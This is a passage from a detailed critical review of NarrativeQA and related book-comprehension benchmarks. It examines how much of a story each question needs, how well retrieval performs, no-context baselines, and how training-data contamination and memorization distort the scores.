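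In *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) object to grouping tests by the length of their texts alone. They propose two measures instead, dispersion (how hard the necessary information is to find) and scope (how much of it there is). Their examples are questions about the Wikipedia article on New York City. Asking for the city's population has low dispersion and small scope. Counting the syllables in the article has a large scope but is straightforward, and explaining what makes the city prominent in the world is hard on both measures. A question about the mayor has higher dispersion than the one about the population, so dispersion covers combining information as well as finding it.

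Goldman and colleagues list NarrativeQA among the factual question sets with low dispersion, whose answers are relatively easy to find. They admit that their placement of tests involves a good deal of subjective judgement, and NarrativeQA's placement does not fit their own definition well. Under that definition, information is harder to find if the wording obscures it, if irrelevant text surrounds it, or if it appears in few places, and all of this applies to the buggy scene. Their broader complaint, that long-text tests mostly require only a small amount of information, fits NarrativeQA better.

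### The wound and the death in *Jacob's Ladder*

Kočiský and colleagues' main example of a question that spans a whole story is about the fatal injury in *Jacob's Ladder*. The character receives the bayonet wound early in the script and dies at the very end. They say the question requires several steps of reasoning over an extremely long distance.

A reader given only the question and the wound scene would answer correctly. The reader knows from the question that Jacob died of an injury, and the scene contains only one serious injury, a bayonet wound to the stomach. The death scene would only add confidence that no later injury killed him. A reader with the whole script has a harder task, because every other injury in it is a possible answer.

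The death scene alone would be much less useful, since the lines that Kočiský and colleagues quote from it do not mention a bayonet.

The reader therefore has little combining left to do. The plot summary also reports the wound and the death separately, and the worker who wrote the question combined them in the phrase "fatal injury". A question such as "Does Jacob survive the bayonet attack?" would have left that step to the reader, although the workers had instructions to avoid yes/no questions.

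The remaining difficulty is finding the right passage. The scene in which Jacob is wounded describes an attack without using the words "fatal", "injury" or "death", and searching for his name doesn't help because the whole script is about him.

Kočiský and colleagues printed two other examples, about Oscar and about the year in which Rogers wakes up. In both, the story excerpt would fit into a single 200-word passage. They describe the three examples as representative and as showing that larger parts of the story are required, but on this reading one passage is enough for each. However, three questions are far too few to estimate how many in the whole set need only one passage.

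### From one passage to twenty

Systems with a retriever and a reader can test how well questions can be answered from a few passages, because the reader never receives the rest of the story. Of the several ways Kočiský and colleagues tried to choose passages, the best compared the words in the question with those in each passage, giving more weight to words that were frequent in the passage but rare elsewhere. This method would give "bayonet" a lot of weight and "Jacob" very little, but the question about Jacob's death does not contain "bayonet".

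They then gave a neural network the 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 most similar passages. Its ROUGE-L scores on the test questions were 11.9, 12.8, 13.4, 14.0 and 14.0. An average test story has about 290 passages, so giving the network 7% of the story instead of 0.3% raised its score by only about two points.

This could mean that the additional passages were the wrong ones, or that the network could not use the right ones. A network given no story text scored 13.2, so the one given passages clearly got very little from them. The experiment is weak evidence about how many passages the questions need.

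Better readers made the method more informative. In *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques*, Mou and colleagues used BART as the reader and compared several retrievers. They started with keyword retrieval, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question. They also built an improved reader, which they first trained to fill in hidden stretches of text in the training books. It processes each passage separately with the question, then uses them all to write the answer.

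| Retriever | Reader | Passages | ROUGE-L on the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | BART | 3 | 24.5 |
| Trained | BART | 3 | 27.0 |
| Trained | Improved BART | 10 | 29.2 |
| Oracle | Improved BART | 10 | 39.3 |

Oracle retrieval is also a keyword search, but the search terms include the right answer. It raised the score by ten points, twice the gain from the trained retriever and the improved reader combined. Mou and colleagues conclude that finding the evidence is a large part of the difficulty.

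Another of their results supports the same conclusion. On the validation questions, they replaced the three-passage reader with one that takes ten. The score rose from 23.2 to 26.0 with keyword retrieval, but only from 25.8 to 26.3 with the trained retriever. If most questions required many passages, the seven extra passages should have helped in both cases. They helped mainly with the weaker retriever, which suggests that their main effect was to make it more likely that the reader received the right passage.

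### Training a retriever without marked evidence

NarrativeQA does not mark where in a story the evidence for an answer is. A retriever that learns from examples therefore has no examples to learn from, and Mou, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Frustratingly Hard Evidence Retrieval for QA Over Books*, had to construct some. They did it in four steps:

1. For each training question, they ran two keyword searches through the book, one with the question alone and one with the question and the right answer.
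2. They took examples of good passages from those that both searches had found, and examples of bad ones from the rest.
3. They kept a good passage only if it contained a stretch of text similar enough to the answer, with a ROUGE-L above 0.7. They kept a bad one only if its best stretch scored below 0.4.
4. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to tell the good passages from the bad.

For a new question, a keyword search picks 32 candidate passages and BERT chooses among them. In the 2021 version, the researchers also trained BERT without questions, by removing a characteristic sentence from a passage and having BERT match the sentence to the passage it came from.

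The method can only learn from evidence that resembles the answer's wording. The reference answer Kočiský and colleagues printed for *Jacob's Ladder* is "A bayonete stabbing to his gut", with "bayonet" misspelt. The lines they quote from the wound scene have "bayonet" and "stomach" instead, so they would fall far short of 0.7. The right passage could end up among the bad examples, unless the second reference answer is closer to the script. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that free-form answers make their training examples noisy.

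### How often the passages contained the answer

Mou and colleagues also checked the retrievers separately from the readers. For each validation question, they searched the five highest-ranked passages for a reference answer. They also computed the ROUGE-L score of the stretch of text most similar to a reference answer.

| Choice of passages | Contain an answer word for word | Most similar stretch, ROUGE-L |
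|---|---|---|
| Keyword retrieval | 19.0% | 47.5 |
| Trained retriever | 24.8% | 53.2 |
| Best possible choice from the 32 candidates | 30.8% | 61.4 |
| Oracle retrieval | 35.8% | 63.9 |

Most reference answers do not appear word for word anywhere in the story, which is why even oracle retrieval reaches only 35.8%. The trained retriever's 24.8% therefore does not mean that it missed the evidence for three-quarters of the questions. Retrieving the wound scene would count as a miss, and so would retrieving the scene with Oscar in the buggy if the reference answer is "her son".

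There must be errors in the other direction too. If the answer is "London", any passage that mentions London counts as a success, even if it is unrelated to the question. The figures are useful for comparing retrievers, but they don't measure how often a reader had the evidence it needed.

### Learning to search from summaries

The summaries can also help make up for the missing evidence. In *Extractive NarrativeQA with Heuristic Pre-Training* (2019), Frermann assumed that one sentence of the summary usually contains the answer, because the workers wrote the questions from the summary. A program compared each summary sentence with the question and both reference answers, and the retriever learned from the most similar sentences. The reader model learned to mark the answer within the summary.

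Frermann then applied both parts to the full stories. The retriever chose 100 sentences, each with the two sentences before it and the two after it, so the reader could receive as many as 500. The system scored 58.5 on the summaries but only 15.2 on the stories. The same reader trained on SQuAD did worse, scoring 48.6 on the summaries and 10.6 on the stories.

Mou and colleagues object that systems in the full-story setting are meant to work without summaries. A summary is written by someone who has understood the book, so a system that learns from one benefits from that person's comprehension. They add that a summary lacks the answers to some questions about a book, which limits the method outside NarrativeQA.

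The objection is fair under the rules, but it is less serious because Frermann's system used summaries only for training, which involved different stories from the test. The advantage also seems to have been small, since a comparable system that Mou and colleagues built in 2020 without summaries scored 15.5.

Frermann's work does not establish how much of the book a question needs. One sentence of a summary can cover a single scene or several chapters. Frermann expected the evidence in the book to often be spread over paragraphs or chapters, but did not measure this.

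### Is it only a test of search?

If a system given ten passages answers as well as one that has read the whole book, the other 280 passages contributed nothing to the answers. Compared with a short reading test like SQuAD, the full-story setting would then add only the problem of finding the right page, and a high score would show that a system can search well and then understand a page or two.

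One reply is that the search itself may take understanding. Kočiský and colleagues found that even people had trouble finding the right passages when they did not know the story, partly because they needed some background about the characters. Frermann gives an example of a system that lacked such understanding. Asked how a man called Claude dies, it answered "knocked down by a little hand-truck", but in the passage it had found Claude narrowly escapes being knocked down, and the correct answer is that he hangs himself.

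*Narrative Knowledge Weaver* goes further, arguing that a passage's importance can depend on a character's earler goals or on later events. For example, a scene in which somebody buys rope looks unimportant until the reader knows what the rope is for. A retriever that compares each passage with the question separately cannot detect this kind of importance.

This reply has some merit, but it changes the premise. In this defense of NarrativeQA as a test of understanding, readers need the whole story to find the relevant passages rather than to answer the question. The reply also applies to only some of the questions. Keyword retrieval, which involves no understanding, raised BART's score by 7.6 points over a version with no story text, while the trained retriever added only another 2.5.

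The oracle retrieval score of 39.3 could be higher or lower than what the same reader would get from passages chosen by a person who knew the book. Oracle retrieval searches for the words of the answer, which for the question about Jacob would include "stabbing" and "gut", so it favours passages containing the words that the reader should produce. Some of the ten-point gain may come from having those words at hand rather than from having the evidence. But the search can also miss a scene that describes the same event in other words.

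It is not a strict upper limit either, because the program that copied the stretch of text most similar to the right answer scored 49.9 on the full stories.

BART scored only 39.3 with the best passages (the oracle result), compared with 66.9 with the summaries. The gap could mean that the questions need the rest of the book, but low scores can have other causes. Some of the reference answers are wrong, and even the human score is only 57.0.

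Correct answers from a story are also especially likely to use different words from the reference answer. When asked what happened to a doctor who had been called to a house, Frermann's system answered "fell into a chair". This is correct but shares no words with the reference answer, which is that he collapsed at the sight of Brenda's body.

### Trees, graphs and repeated searches

Newer systems are designed to give the answering model more than a few separate passages. If NarrativeQA's questions often required combining distant passages or judging the whole story, these systems should have a clear advantage on the benchmark.

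RAPTOR, from 2024, groups similar passages and has a language model summarize each group. It then groups and summarizes the summaries until it has a tree with the original text at the bottom and broad summaries at the top. The retriever can choose from any level. *Beyond Chunking* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared RAPTOR on NarrativeQA with ordinary retrieval and with the paper's own system, DISRetrieval. DISRetrieval also uses a tree, but bases it on how sentences relate to one another, for example as a contrast or an elaboration. Every method could pass on the same amount of text.

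| Method | ROUGE |
|---|---|
| Single sentences | 28.2 |
| Passages of up to 100 words | 28.4 |
| Tree made by repeatedly halving the text | 28.9 |
| RAPTOR | 30.2 |
| DISRetrieval | 30.3 |

The two best trees gain about two points over plain passages. Chen and colleagues call this a substantial improvement, but it is small for methods that take the structure of the whole story into account. RAPTOR can pass summaries to the reader, and NarrativeQA's workers wrote their answers from summaries, so part of its gain may come from a closer match in wording. DISRetrieval uses its summaries only to guide the search and gives the reader original sentences, so its gain comes from choosing better sentences, not from showing the reader an overview.

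HippoRAG 2 connects passages through a graph of the people, places and things in them, so that a search can move from one passage to a related one. *From RAG to Memory* (2025), which introduced it, reports an average gain of 7 points over standard retrieval on tests of association, which include questions written to require several linked facts. The paper uses NarrativeQA to test "sense-making", and the gain there was slight. This may be because few NarrativeQA questions depend on combining facts from separate passages, or because such a graph misses the connections that matter in a story. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* makes the latter criticism of earlier systems, whose entities, relations and summaries do not directly record the role a piece of evidence plays in the plot.

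Other systems search more than once. *ComoRAG* (2025) describes one that remembers what it has found and uses it to search further. On EN.MC, a set of multiple-choice questions about novels, its accuracy rose from 64.6% with a single search to 72.9%, and two or three rounds were usually enough. The paper reports relative gains in F1 of up to 19% on questions that require understanding how the plot develops. Repeated search therefore helps with some questions about novels, but the 72.9% is not a NarrativeQA score, and multiple-choice options can guide a search in ways that open questions like NarrativeQA's don't allow. *Storyline Trees* (2026) combines summaries organized by storyline with up to ten rounds of retrieval, and tests this approach on LiteraryQA.

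Simple retrieval does badly on LiteraryQA. In *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues (2026) compared ways of cutting texts into passages and gave a language model the five best passages for each question. A model judge graded the answers from 1 to 5. The best method averaged 2.10 on LiteraryQA and the worst averaged 1.45, while every method scored above 4.4 on SQuAD.

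Śmigielski and colleagues also report that the five retrieved passages included a relevant one for up to 88% of the LiteraryQA questions. This figure is misleading because they counted every passage from the right book as relevant when the answer did not appear word for word in the text. For such questions, a success shows only that the retriever found the right book.

### Fragments against the whole text

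Bonomo and colleagues left retrieval out of their tests of LiteraryQA because they wanted to measure how well models understand entire narratives. They argue that small fragments "can disrupt the narrative flow", which matters where coherence and the order of events are essential. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they leave retrieval for future work.

Their models had the full text and received average grades between 2.84 and 3.30 from Prometheus 2, well above the 2.10 that Śmigielski and colleagues found with five retrieved passages. The models and the judges were different, so the gap may have little to do with the amount of text.

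A system given only passages can even score higher on ROUGE-L than one given the full text. Mou and colleagues' best system scored 29.2 with ten passages, while Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 20.8 on the test books with the full text. The difference could be because BART, which Mou and colleagues used, was trained on the workers' answers.

### The comparison that would decide it

To find out how much of the story the questions need, researchers would have to vary only the amount of text. Chen and colleagues did this for QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. They gave one language model either the full paper (4,170 words on average) or only the passages that people had marked as evidence (129 words on average). The rest of the paper didn't help the model answer these questions: its F1 was 48.8 with the full papers and 50.7 with the evidence alone.

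They could not repeat the experiment on NarrativeQA because it does not mark the passages that support each answer. Newer datasets include this information. *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026), for example, presents questions about books and lists the sections each question spans, so researchers can score how well a system finds the relevant sections separately from how well it answers.

Yang (2024), in *Retrieval Or Holistic Understanding?*, offers a method that does not need marked evidence. It gives a model random stretches of a text, short and long, and records how often the model can answer from them. Suppose a story has L passages, and the shortest stretch that is enough for the answer has λ passages and occurs only once. A random stretch of C passages, where C is at least λ, then contains it with a probability of

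(C − λ + 1) / (L − λ + 1).

If a story has 290 passages and a question needs just one, a random half of the story is enough 50% of the time. If the question needs a stretch of 100 passages, a random half is enough only 24% of the time, and a tenth is never enough. Yang estimates λ from the pattern of right and wrong answers, allowing for lucky guesses and for answers that come from the model's training. Across 44 existing tasks, the share of questions that depend on a large part of the text ranged from 0% to 90%.

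Yang's method is less suited to stories because it uses unbroken stretches of text. If the question about Jacob required both the wound and the death, only a stretch covering nearly the whole script would contain them. The method would then classify it with questions about the whole text, although 400 words from two places would be enough to answer it. It can therefore identify questions that only require finding a passage, but it can't distinguish those that require combining passages from those that require judging the whole text.

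For NarrativeQA, the deciding experiment would therefore need people to read a sample of the stories and mark every passage that bears on each question. One model, with a context window large enough for the longest story, would then answer each question from four different texts:

- the single most useful marked passage
- all the marked passages
- the same number of passages chosen by a retriever that sees only the question
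- the whole story

Readers would first remove questions with wrong reference answers, and then a judge with access to the story would grade the answers. The researchers would also need to know which questions the model can answer without any text.

If a model did as well with the single passage as with all the marked ones, the questions would rarely require combining passages. If it did better with the marked passages than with the retrieved ones, the difference would measure how hard the relevant passages are to find. If it did clearly better with the whole story than with all the marked passages, that would support the premise that the questions need the whole story, provided that the readers had not overlooked any evidence. A worse result with the whole story would be harder to interpret, because the model might have lost track of the relevant part.

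The experiment would not take very much work. At 250 words a minute, one person could read 20 test stories of average length, which would have roughly 600 questions in total, in about 77 hours.

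## Answering by guesswork or from memory instead of reading

It only matters how much of the story a question needs if the answer comes from the story at all. The fourth premise of the argument for NarrativeQA is that a system cannot get the answer without the text. One of the examples that Kočiský and colleagues printed shows how this premise can fail. The question is "In what year did Rogers awaken from his deep slumber?", the answer is 2419, and the book is called *Armageddon 2419 A.D.*

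A system can find the year by reading, since Rogers gives it in one paragraph of the story. But there are other ways to get the answer:

- taking the year from the title
- remembering the Wikipedia plot summary, in which Rogers sleeps for 492 years and wakes in 2419
- remembering the book itself

Guessing from the wording would not work here, because the question calls for a year and hints at a long sleep but gives no clue that the year is 2419. A guess is much more likely to be right for "How is Oscar related to Dana?", because there are few common family relationships.

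Guessing and remembering are separate problems. An easily guessed question is a flaw in the test and helps every system. Whether a model can answer from memory depends on its training, so the same question can be a fair test of one model and worthless for another.

### A network that never saw a story

To test how well guessing works, researchers can train a system on the questions and answers without giving it the story text. This is called a no-context baseline. Kočiský and colleagues built one from a small neural network that took in the question and wrote an answer. They suggested that such a network might infer what kind of answer a question called for and produce one of that kind.

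The table compares it with their networks on the test questions in the full-story setting. MRR (mean reciprocal rank) measures how well a system picks the right answer from the thirty or so for the same story.

| System | Story text | BLEU-1 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-context baseline | None | 15.9 | 4.1 | 13.2 | 0.202 |
| Best reader | 1 passage | 16.1 | 3.6 | 11.9 | 0.161 |
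| Best reader | 20 passages | 19.1 | 4.4 | 14.0 | 0.179 |
| Span-prediction model | Retrieved passages | 5.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | – |
| Random ranking | None | – | – | – | 0.133 |

The best reader, given 4,000 words of the story, scored less than one ROUGE-L point higher than a network given none of it. Given a single passage, the reader scored lower than that network. In ranking candidate answers, a network that saw none of the story beat every network given passages from it. Kočiský and colleagues acknowledged that their reader had clearly failed to use the passages.

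A program needs to know very little to beat chance at ranking. Suppose that nine of a story's thirty answers are people, which matches the 30.5% of questions in the original sample that ask for a person. Suppose also that a program can tell people from everything else but can do nothing more. When a question asks for a person, it puts the nine people first, in random order. For every other question it puts the other 21 answers first, also in random order. Its average score over the thirty questions is

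(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9) / 30 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/21) / 30 = (2.829 + 3.645) / 30 = 0.216.

This is higher than the score of any of the networks in the table, and the program knows nothing about the story.

### Points for wrong guesses

ROUGE-L scores guesses too highly. One NarrativeQA question asks why a princess lets Ermyntrude pretend to be her, and a reference answer is "Because she is timid". A system without the story might guess "Because she is in love". This is wrong, but it shares three words in order with the reference, so it scores 2 × 3 / (5 + 4) = 0.67. A system can guess those three words from the question alone, since answers to "why" questions often start with "because" and a princess is a "she". A wrong guess at the year in which Rogers wakes would score 0.

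The no-context baseline may therefore have got far fewer than 13% of the answers right, since most of its 13.2 points could have come from words like "because", "she" and "the".

The baseline was higher by 2021. In *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques*, Mou and colleagues trained BART on the questions and answers alone, and it scored 16.8 on the test questions. Their best full system, which retrieved ten passages, scored 29.2. BART without the story also scored higher than some systems that had it, including Frermann's (15.2) and an earlier one by Mou's group (15.5). Those two systems had to copy their answers from the text, which is a handicap when the reference answers are in someone else's words. But T5, a language model that writes its own answers, scored 16.9 on the validation questions with three passages from a keyword search, the same as BART scored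 on them with no passages.

Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 20.8 on the test books when given the full text, only four points more than BART scored with nothing to read. This small gap does not mean that Haiku got almost nothing from the books, because BART had trained on the workers' answers and Haiku had not.

### What the baseline proves

A reading system has to score higher than a no-context baseline. A ROUGE-L score of 17 from a system trained on NarrativeQA's answers is no evidence that the system read anything.

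The 12.4 points between BART's 16.8 and the best system's score measure how much the passages helped, but not how much of that help came from reading. A system with the story can also make better guesses. If a question asks who did something, a few passages provide the names of the main characters, and the system can pick the most frequent one without understanding what anybody did. The full system may also have read the answers to some questions that BART happened to guess, and the 12.4 points would leave those out.

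A low baseline also doesn't prove that the questions are hard to guess, because a better model may guess more of the answers. BART scored 3.7 points more than the 2018 network on the same questions. Some of this gain may come from memory rather than guessing, because BART was trained on a large amount of other text before it was trained on NarrativeQA and could have picked up facts about some of the books. A no-context baseline that uses a pre-trained language model therefore measures guessing and memory together.

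### Numbers in place of names

The networks of 2018 had little chance of answering from memory, because they learned from NarrativeQA's training stories, none of which appear in the test part. Kočiský and colleagues also replaced the names of characters and places with numbered markers, an idea taken from the CNN/Daily Mail test. They shuffled the numbers during training and testing so that a network could not learn anything about a particular marker. They said they did this because the networks would have to handle stories with names they had never seen, but the markers also kept a network from connecting a name with a plot.

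The replacement treated a word as a name if it began with a capital letter and never appeared in lowercase. This rule misses some names. One NarrativeQA question is how a man called Christopher atones for his sin, and the answer is that he helps Will escape. The rule would leave Will's name in place if the story also used "will" as a verb.

Markers would offer much less protection against a current language model. They would replace Rogers' name in his story but leave the years 1898, 1927 and 2419 and the account of his long sleep. A model trained on the book could identify it from these details. Kočiský and colleagues report results only for texts with markers, so their experiments do not show how much difference the names made.

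### Why these stories are easy to remember

Contamination is the presence of a test's material in a model's training data. NarrativeQA is exposed to it because its material is online. The books are free on Project Gutenberg and the scripts are on fan sites, so a model may have learned from the works themselves. The plot summaries are on Wikipedia, and DeepMind released them online with the questions and answers in 2017.

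Memorized summaries are probably a bigger problem than memorized books. A summary is far shorter than its story, so there is much less to memorize. It also contains all that a system needs, because the workers wrote the questions and reference answers from it. A model that has memorized the summary is in effect taking the summary version of the test, on which BART scored 66.9, compared with 29.2 on the full-story version. Such a model may also have memorized some of the wording the workers used.

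Other writing about a book also helps models answer from memory. *NovelQA* points out that films, fan works and reviews leave out small details of a novel. These works spread widely and end up in training data, so models are more likely to know what they include than what they omit. NovelQA deliberately includes questions about minor details because GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 tended to overlook them in early trials. NarrativeQA's questions, by contrast, are about whatever a summary writer found worth mentioning, and reviews and study guides often mention the same things. Not showing the stories to the question writers therefore made the questions easier to answer from memory, although no system of 2017 could benefit.

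Models' exposure must vary a great deal between works. The books in LiteraryQA include *The Call of the Wild* and *Tarzan of the Apes*, but also *Lisbeth Longfrock*, by the Norwegian writer Hans Aanrud. This variation could help separate memory from guessing, because a book's fame doesn't make answers easier to guess from the wording of the questions. If a model without the text did much better on famous books than on obscure ones, across many of each, memory would be the likely cause.

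NovelQA withholds its answers and the passages that support them, to keep both out of training data. Bonomo and colleagues call contamination "an increasingly legitimate concern", but they published LiteraryQA in full so that other researchers can study errors and test new scoring methods. Withholding the answers stops a model from memorizing them, but not from relying on its memory of the novel. SCROLLS also keeps NarrativeQA's test answers private, which gives even less protection because DeepMind had already published them.

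### Title, full text and summary

A closed-book test gives a language model only the question, and at most the title of the work, to measure what it can answer from its training. Bonomo and colleagues ran such a test on LiteraryQA with five models, giving them the title. They also tested the models with the full text and with the summary. The table shows the average grades from Prometheus 2, on a scale from 1 to 5.

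| Model | Title only | Full text | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.89 | 3.12 | 4.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.81 | 2.98 | 4.17 |
| NExtLong-8B | 1.68 | 2.84 | 4.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.61 | 2.84 | 3.98 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.59 | 3.15 | 4.11 |
| Average | 1.72 | 2.99 | 4.09 |

The lowest possible grade is 1, so the models got something right when given only the title. If every answer had been either completely right or completely wrong, an average of 1.72 would mean that 18% were right. In practice, some were probably partly right.

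The full text raised the average grade by 1.27, so these models did not get most of their full-text grades from memory alone. Memory does not explain their ranking either, since GLM-4-9B had the lowest grade with the title and the highest with the full text.

Bonomo and colleagues don't report a run without the title, which would have helped to separate guessing from memory. A title can also give an answer away, as with Rogers. All five models are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the figures leave out the study's two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which may well have memorized more. So the 1.72 is not a good estimate of how much a large model has memorized about these books.

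The last column is the most worrying. Every model scored about one grade point higher with the summary than with the full text, so a model that remembered the summaries perfectly could get a better grade without reading the books than any of these models got with the full text.

### GPT-4 without the novels

NovelQA's closed-book test used larger models, though they are now old (the GPT-4 version is from January 2024). The models answered each question twice, once by choosing from four options and once in their own words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

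| Model | Four options, no novel | Four options, with novel | Own words, no novel | Own words, with novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.9 | 71.8 | 34.3 | 46.9 |
| Claude 2.1 | 51.8 | 66.8 | 22.4 | 46.0 |
| InternLM2-Chat-20b | 33.1 | 49.2 | 15.5 | 32.4 |
| InternLM2-Chat-7b | 33.6 | 43.5 | 14.1 | 30.9 |

Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the 60.9% is less impressive than it looks. The answers GPT-4 wrote in its own words are more informative, because a lucky guess is much less likely. On those, its score without the novel was 73% of its score with it.

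GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were almost equal in the last column, but GPT-4 was 12 points ahead when the models answered without the novels. Two models can therefore have the same score on a test of long texts even though one could have produced far more of its answers from memory, and their scores with the text are not enough to detect this.

Memory may also be involved in another NovelQA result. On questions whose evidence comes after the first 100,000 tokens, GPT-4 with the novel got 59.2% right when choosing from four options and 32.0% when answering in its own words. Both figures are slightly below its closed-book scores. GPT-4 could take in 128,000 tokens, while the novels average over 200,000, and the researchers cut off whatever did not fit. For many of these questions, GPT-4 had not received the relevant passage and could only guess or remember. The comparison is rough because the closed-book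 scores cover all the questions, wherever their evidence appears.

### Wrong without the text, right with it

A closed-book test seems to be a simple way to rule out memory. If a model answers a question correctly only when it has the text, it must have found the answer by reading.

Apart from luck, something in the text made the difference, but not necessarily the passage with the answer, because the text can also help a model use what it learned in training.

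The question about "the fatal injury that Jacob sustains" could refer to any number of Jacobs, so a model given only the question might well get it wrong. A model that also has the script of *Jacob's Ladder* can recognize the film from the title page or the scenes in Vietnam, and may then recall the Wikipedia summary, in which an unseen assailant bayonets Jacob in the gut. The script would then have led the model to the right answer, even though it did not need the scene in which Jacob is wounded.

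Giving the model the title in the closed-book test partly solves the problem of identifying the work. A stricter test would also provide a list of characters and a few pages unrelated to the question. If the model could then answer, it had used the full text only to identify the work.

Even a model that uses the right passage may benefit from having seen the story before. Kočiský and colleagues found that people who did not know a story had trouble finding the relevant parts of it. A model that knows the plot in outline has an advantage in finding them. It is still reading, but its score is weaker evidence of how it would do with a story that is new to it. A closed-book test cannot detect this advantage, because the model benefits only when it has the text.

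A model that can answer a question correctly without the text may still read the text when it has it, so a correct answer from that model doesn't show whether it read the text.

### Films from their titles alone

Recent models can remember enough about films to do at least some tasks with almost none of the text. In *CineSubBench*, Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei (2026) had models use a film's subtitles to write a short account of its premise, a full synopsis, and a sentence on its message. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, compared these with reference texts and graded them from 1 to 5. The models did not get the film's title and were told to use only the subtitles.

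For 50 of the films, the researchers then gave five models only the title and the year of release. In a separate experiment with 20 films, they swapped the names of two central characters throughout the subtitles and the reference texts. The table gives the average grade across the three tasks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Subtitles | Title and year | Difference | Change after exchanging names |
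|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.65 | 3.73 | +0.07 (−0.05 to 0.19) | −0.48 (−0.82 to −0.17) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.77 | 3.75 | −0.02 (−0.13 to 0.09) | −0.35 (−0.57 to −0.15) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.55 | 3.51 | −0.04 (−0.20 to 0.13) | −0.20 (−0.45 to 0.03) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.18 | 2.96 | −0.22 (−0.40 to −0.05) | −0.12 (−0.30 to 0.07) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.40 | 2.17 | −0.23 (−0.47 to −0.01) | −0.22 (−0.53 to 0.10) |

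Having two hours of dialogue instead of just a title and a year made no clear difference for the first three models. GPT-5.6 Sol's synopses even scored slightly higher from the title (3.54) than from the subtitles (3.38). All five models were also better at naming the film's genre from the title than from the subtitles.

These results do not apply directly to NarrativeQA's scripts. Subtitles leave out who is speaking and what happens on screen, so the models had less to gain from reading them than from reading a script. A NarrativeQA question can also ask about a single event that a good synopsis might leave out. But NarrativeQA's questions come from plot summaries, and a model that can write a decent synopsis from a title can probably answer some of them without reading the script.

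### What exchanging names can show

Exchanging characters' names makes the text contradict what the model remembers. If someone exchanged "Dana" and "Peter" throughout the script of *Ghostbusters II*, Oscar would become Peter's son. A model that follows the new script will say so, while one that relies on memory will still call Oscar Dana's son.

All five models in CineSubBench got lower grades after the exchange, although only the drops for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were clearly larger than chance would explain. GPT-5.6 Sol's grades fell from 4.70 to 3.80 for the premise and from 3.30 to 2.70 for the synopsis. Its grade for the film's message, which rarely depends on the characters' names, did not fall.

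Memory could explain this if the models had learned about the film in training and so attributed some actions to the wrong character. But the altered text may just be harder to follow, since the pronouns no longer fit the names if one character is a man and the other a woman. Nayeem and colleagues add that names differ in their cultural associations, how common they are, and how a model splits them into tokens. They conclude only that the models are sensitive to the exchange as a whole. The judge may also have contributed, since it too is a language model and may have learned about the original films in training.

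Together, the two experiments make memory a little more likely as an explanation. The three models that did about as well from the title as from the subtitles include the two with the largest drops. This is the expected pattern if models that learned more about a film in training are more likely to answer from memory. With five models and 20 films, it could be a coincidence.

However, GPT-5.6 Sol clearly did not rely on memory alone. If it had ignored the subtitles and retold the films from memory, it would have had two central characters the wrong way round every time, and a score of 3.80 for the premise would be surprisingly high. A model that can describe a film from its title alone can still follow the text when it has one.

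A model that shows no drop may still be relying on memory. It could identify the film, detect from an early scene that two names have been swapped, and adjust what it has memorized.

A better version of the test would use both famous and obscure works, and replace each name with a new one that suits the character. Scores should fall about equally for both groups if the new names mainly make the text harder to read, but mainly for the famous works if the answers had come from memory.

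### Where the script and the summary disagree

NarrativeQA questions with a faulty reference answer can test a model's memory without any change to the text. For the question about the sniper in *Phone Booth*, a model that answers "the phone book" has used the script. The answer "a toy robot" is scored as correct, but a model that gives it has remembered the summary or the finished film, since nobody would guess a toy robot from the question.

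The works paired with the wrong summary, such as *Point Break*, can be used in the same way. If a model often gave the reference answers to the 320 questions about wrongly paired books, it could not have got them from the books it received.

Such cases offer some evidence of reading. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the script of *Miami Vice*, rather than the reference answers, on where a gunfight takes place. But Bohnet and colleagues found this example by looking at answers that disagreed with the references. Any answer that Gemini had repeated from memory of the summary would have been marked correct and left out of their sample. A fair count would start from all the questions on which the text and the summary disagree and record how often a model follows each.

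## How later tests of book comprehension changed the design

When DeepMind and Oxford made NarrativeQA, no language model remembered the plots of famous novels. Later test makers had to deal with models that did, and some also had older complaints about the range of questions and the scoring. They changed who writes the questions, what the writers read, how a system answers and who may see the data. Most of these changes make one of the four premises safer but give up something that NarrativeQA has.

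### Questions that a summary would not suggest

The workers who wrote NarrativeQA's questions could ask only about what a plot summary mentions, which limits the first premise. For FairytaleQA, a set of questions about fairy tales, Xu and colleagues had the question writers read the tales and write questions in seven categories, including feelings, causes and predictions. This guarantees some questions of each kind. Systems answer in their own words, and the data are public. But fairy tales are short, so a high score is no evidence that a system can locate information in a novel.

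Sang and colleagues built TVSHOWGUESS without question writers, because a television script already records who says each line. They hid the main characters' names and asked the system to identify the speakers. This tests knowledge of characters' personalities and past experiences, which they had found missing from NarrativeQA, and the right answer is indisputable. In 2022 their best systems did much worse than people, who made almost no mistakes. However, the format tests only understanding of character, and a language model trained on the scripts of a popular series may answer from memorized text.

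### Writers who had read the whole text

QuALITY, a multiple-choice test that Pang, Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, uses fiction and other texts with an average of 5,159 tokens. Its question writers read each text in full. Other people then tried the questions without enough time to read properly, and could answer only about half of them. NarrativeQA never had such a direct check that skimming is not enough. People with enough time got 93.5% right, and the best model of 2022 got 55.4%. The drawback is the size of the texts, which Bonomo and colleagues no longer count as long.

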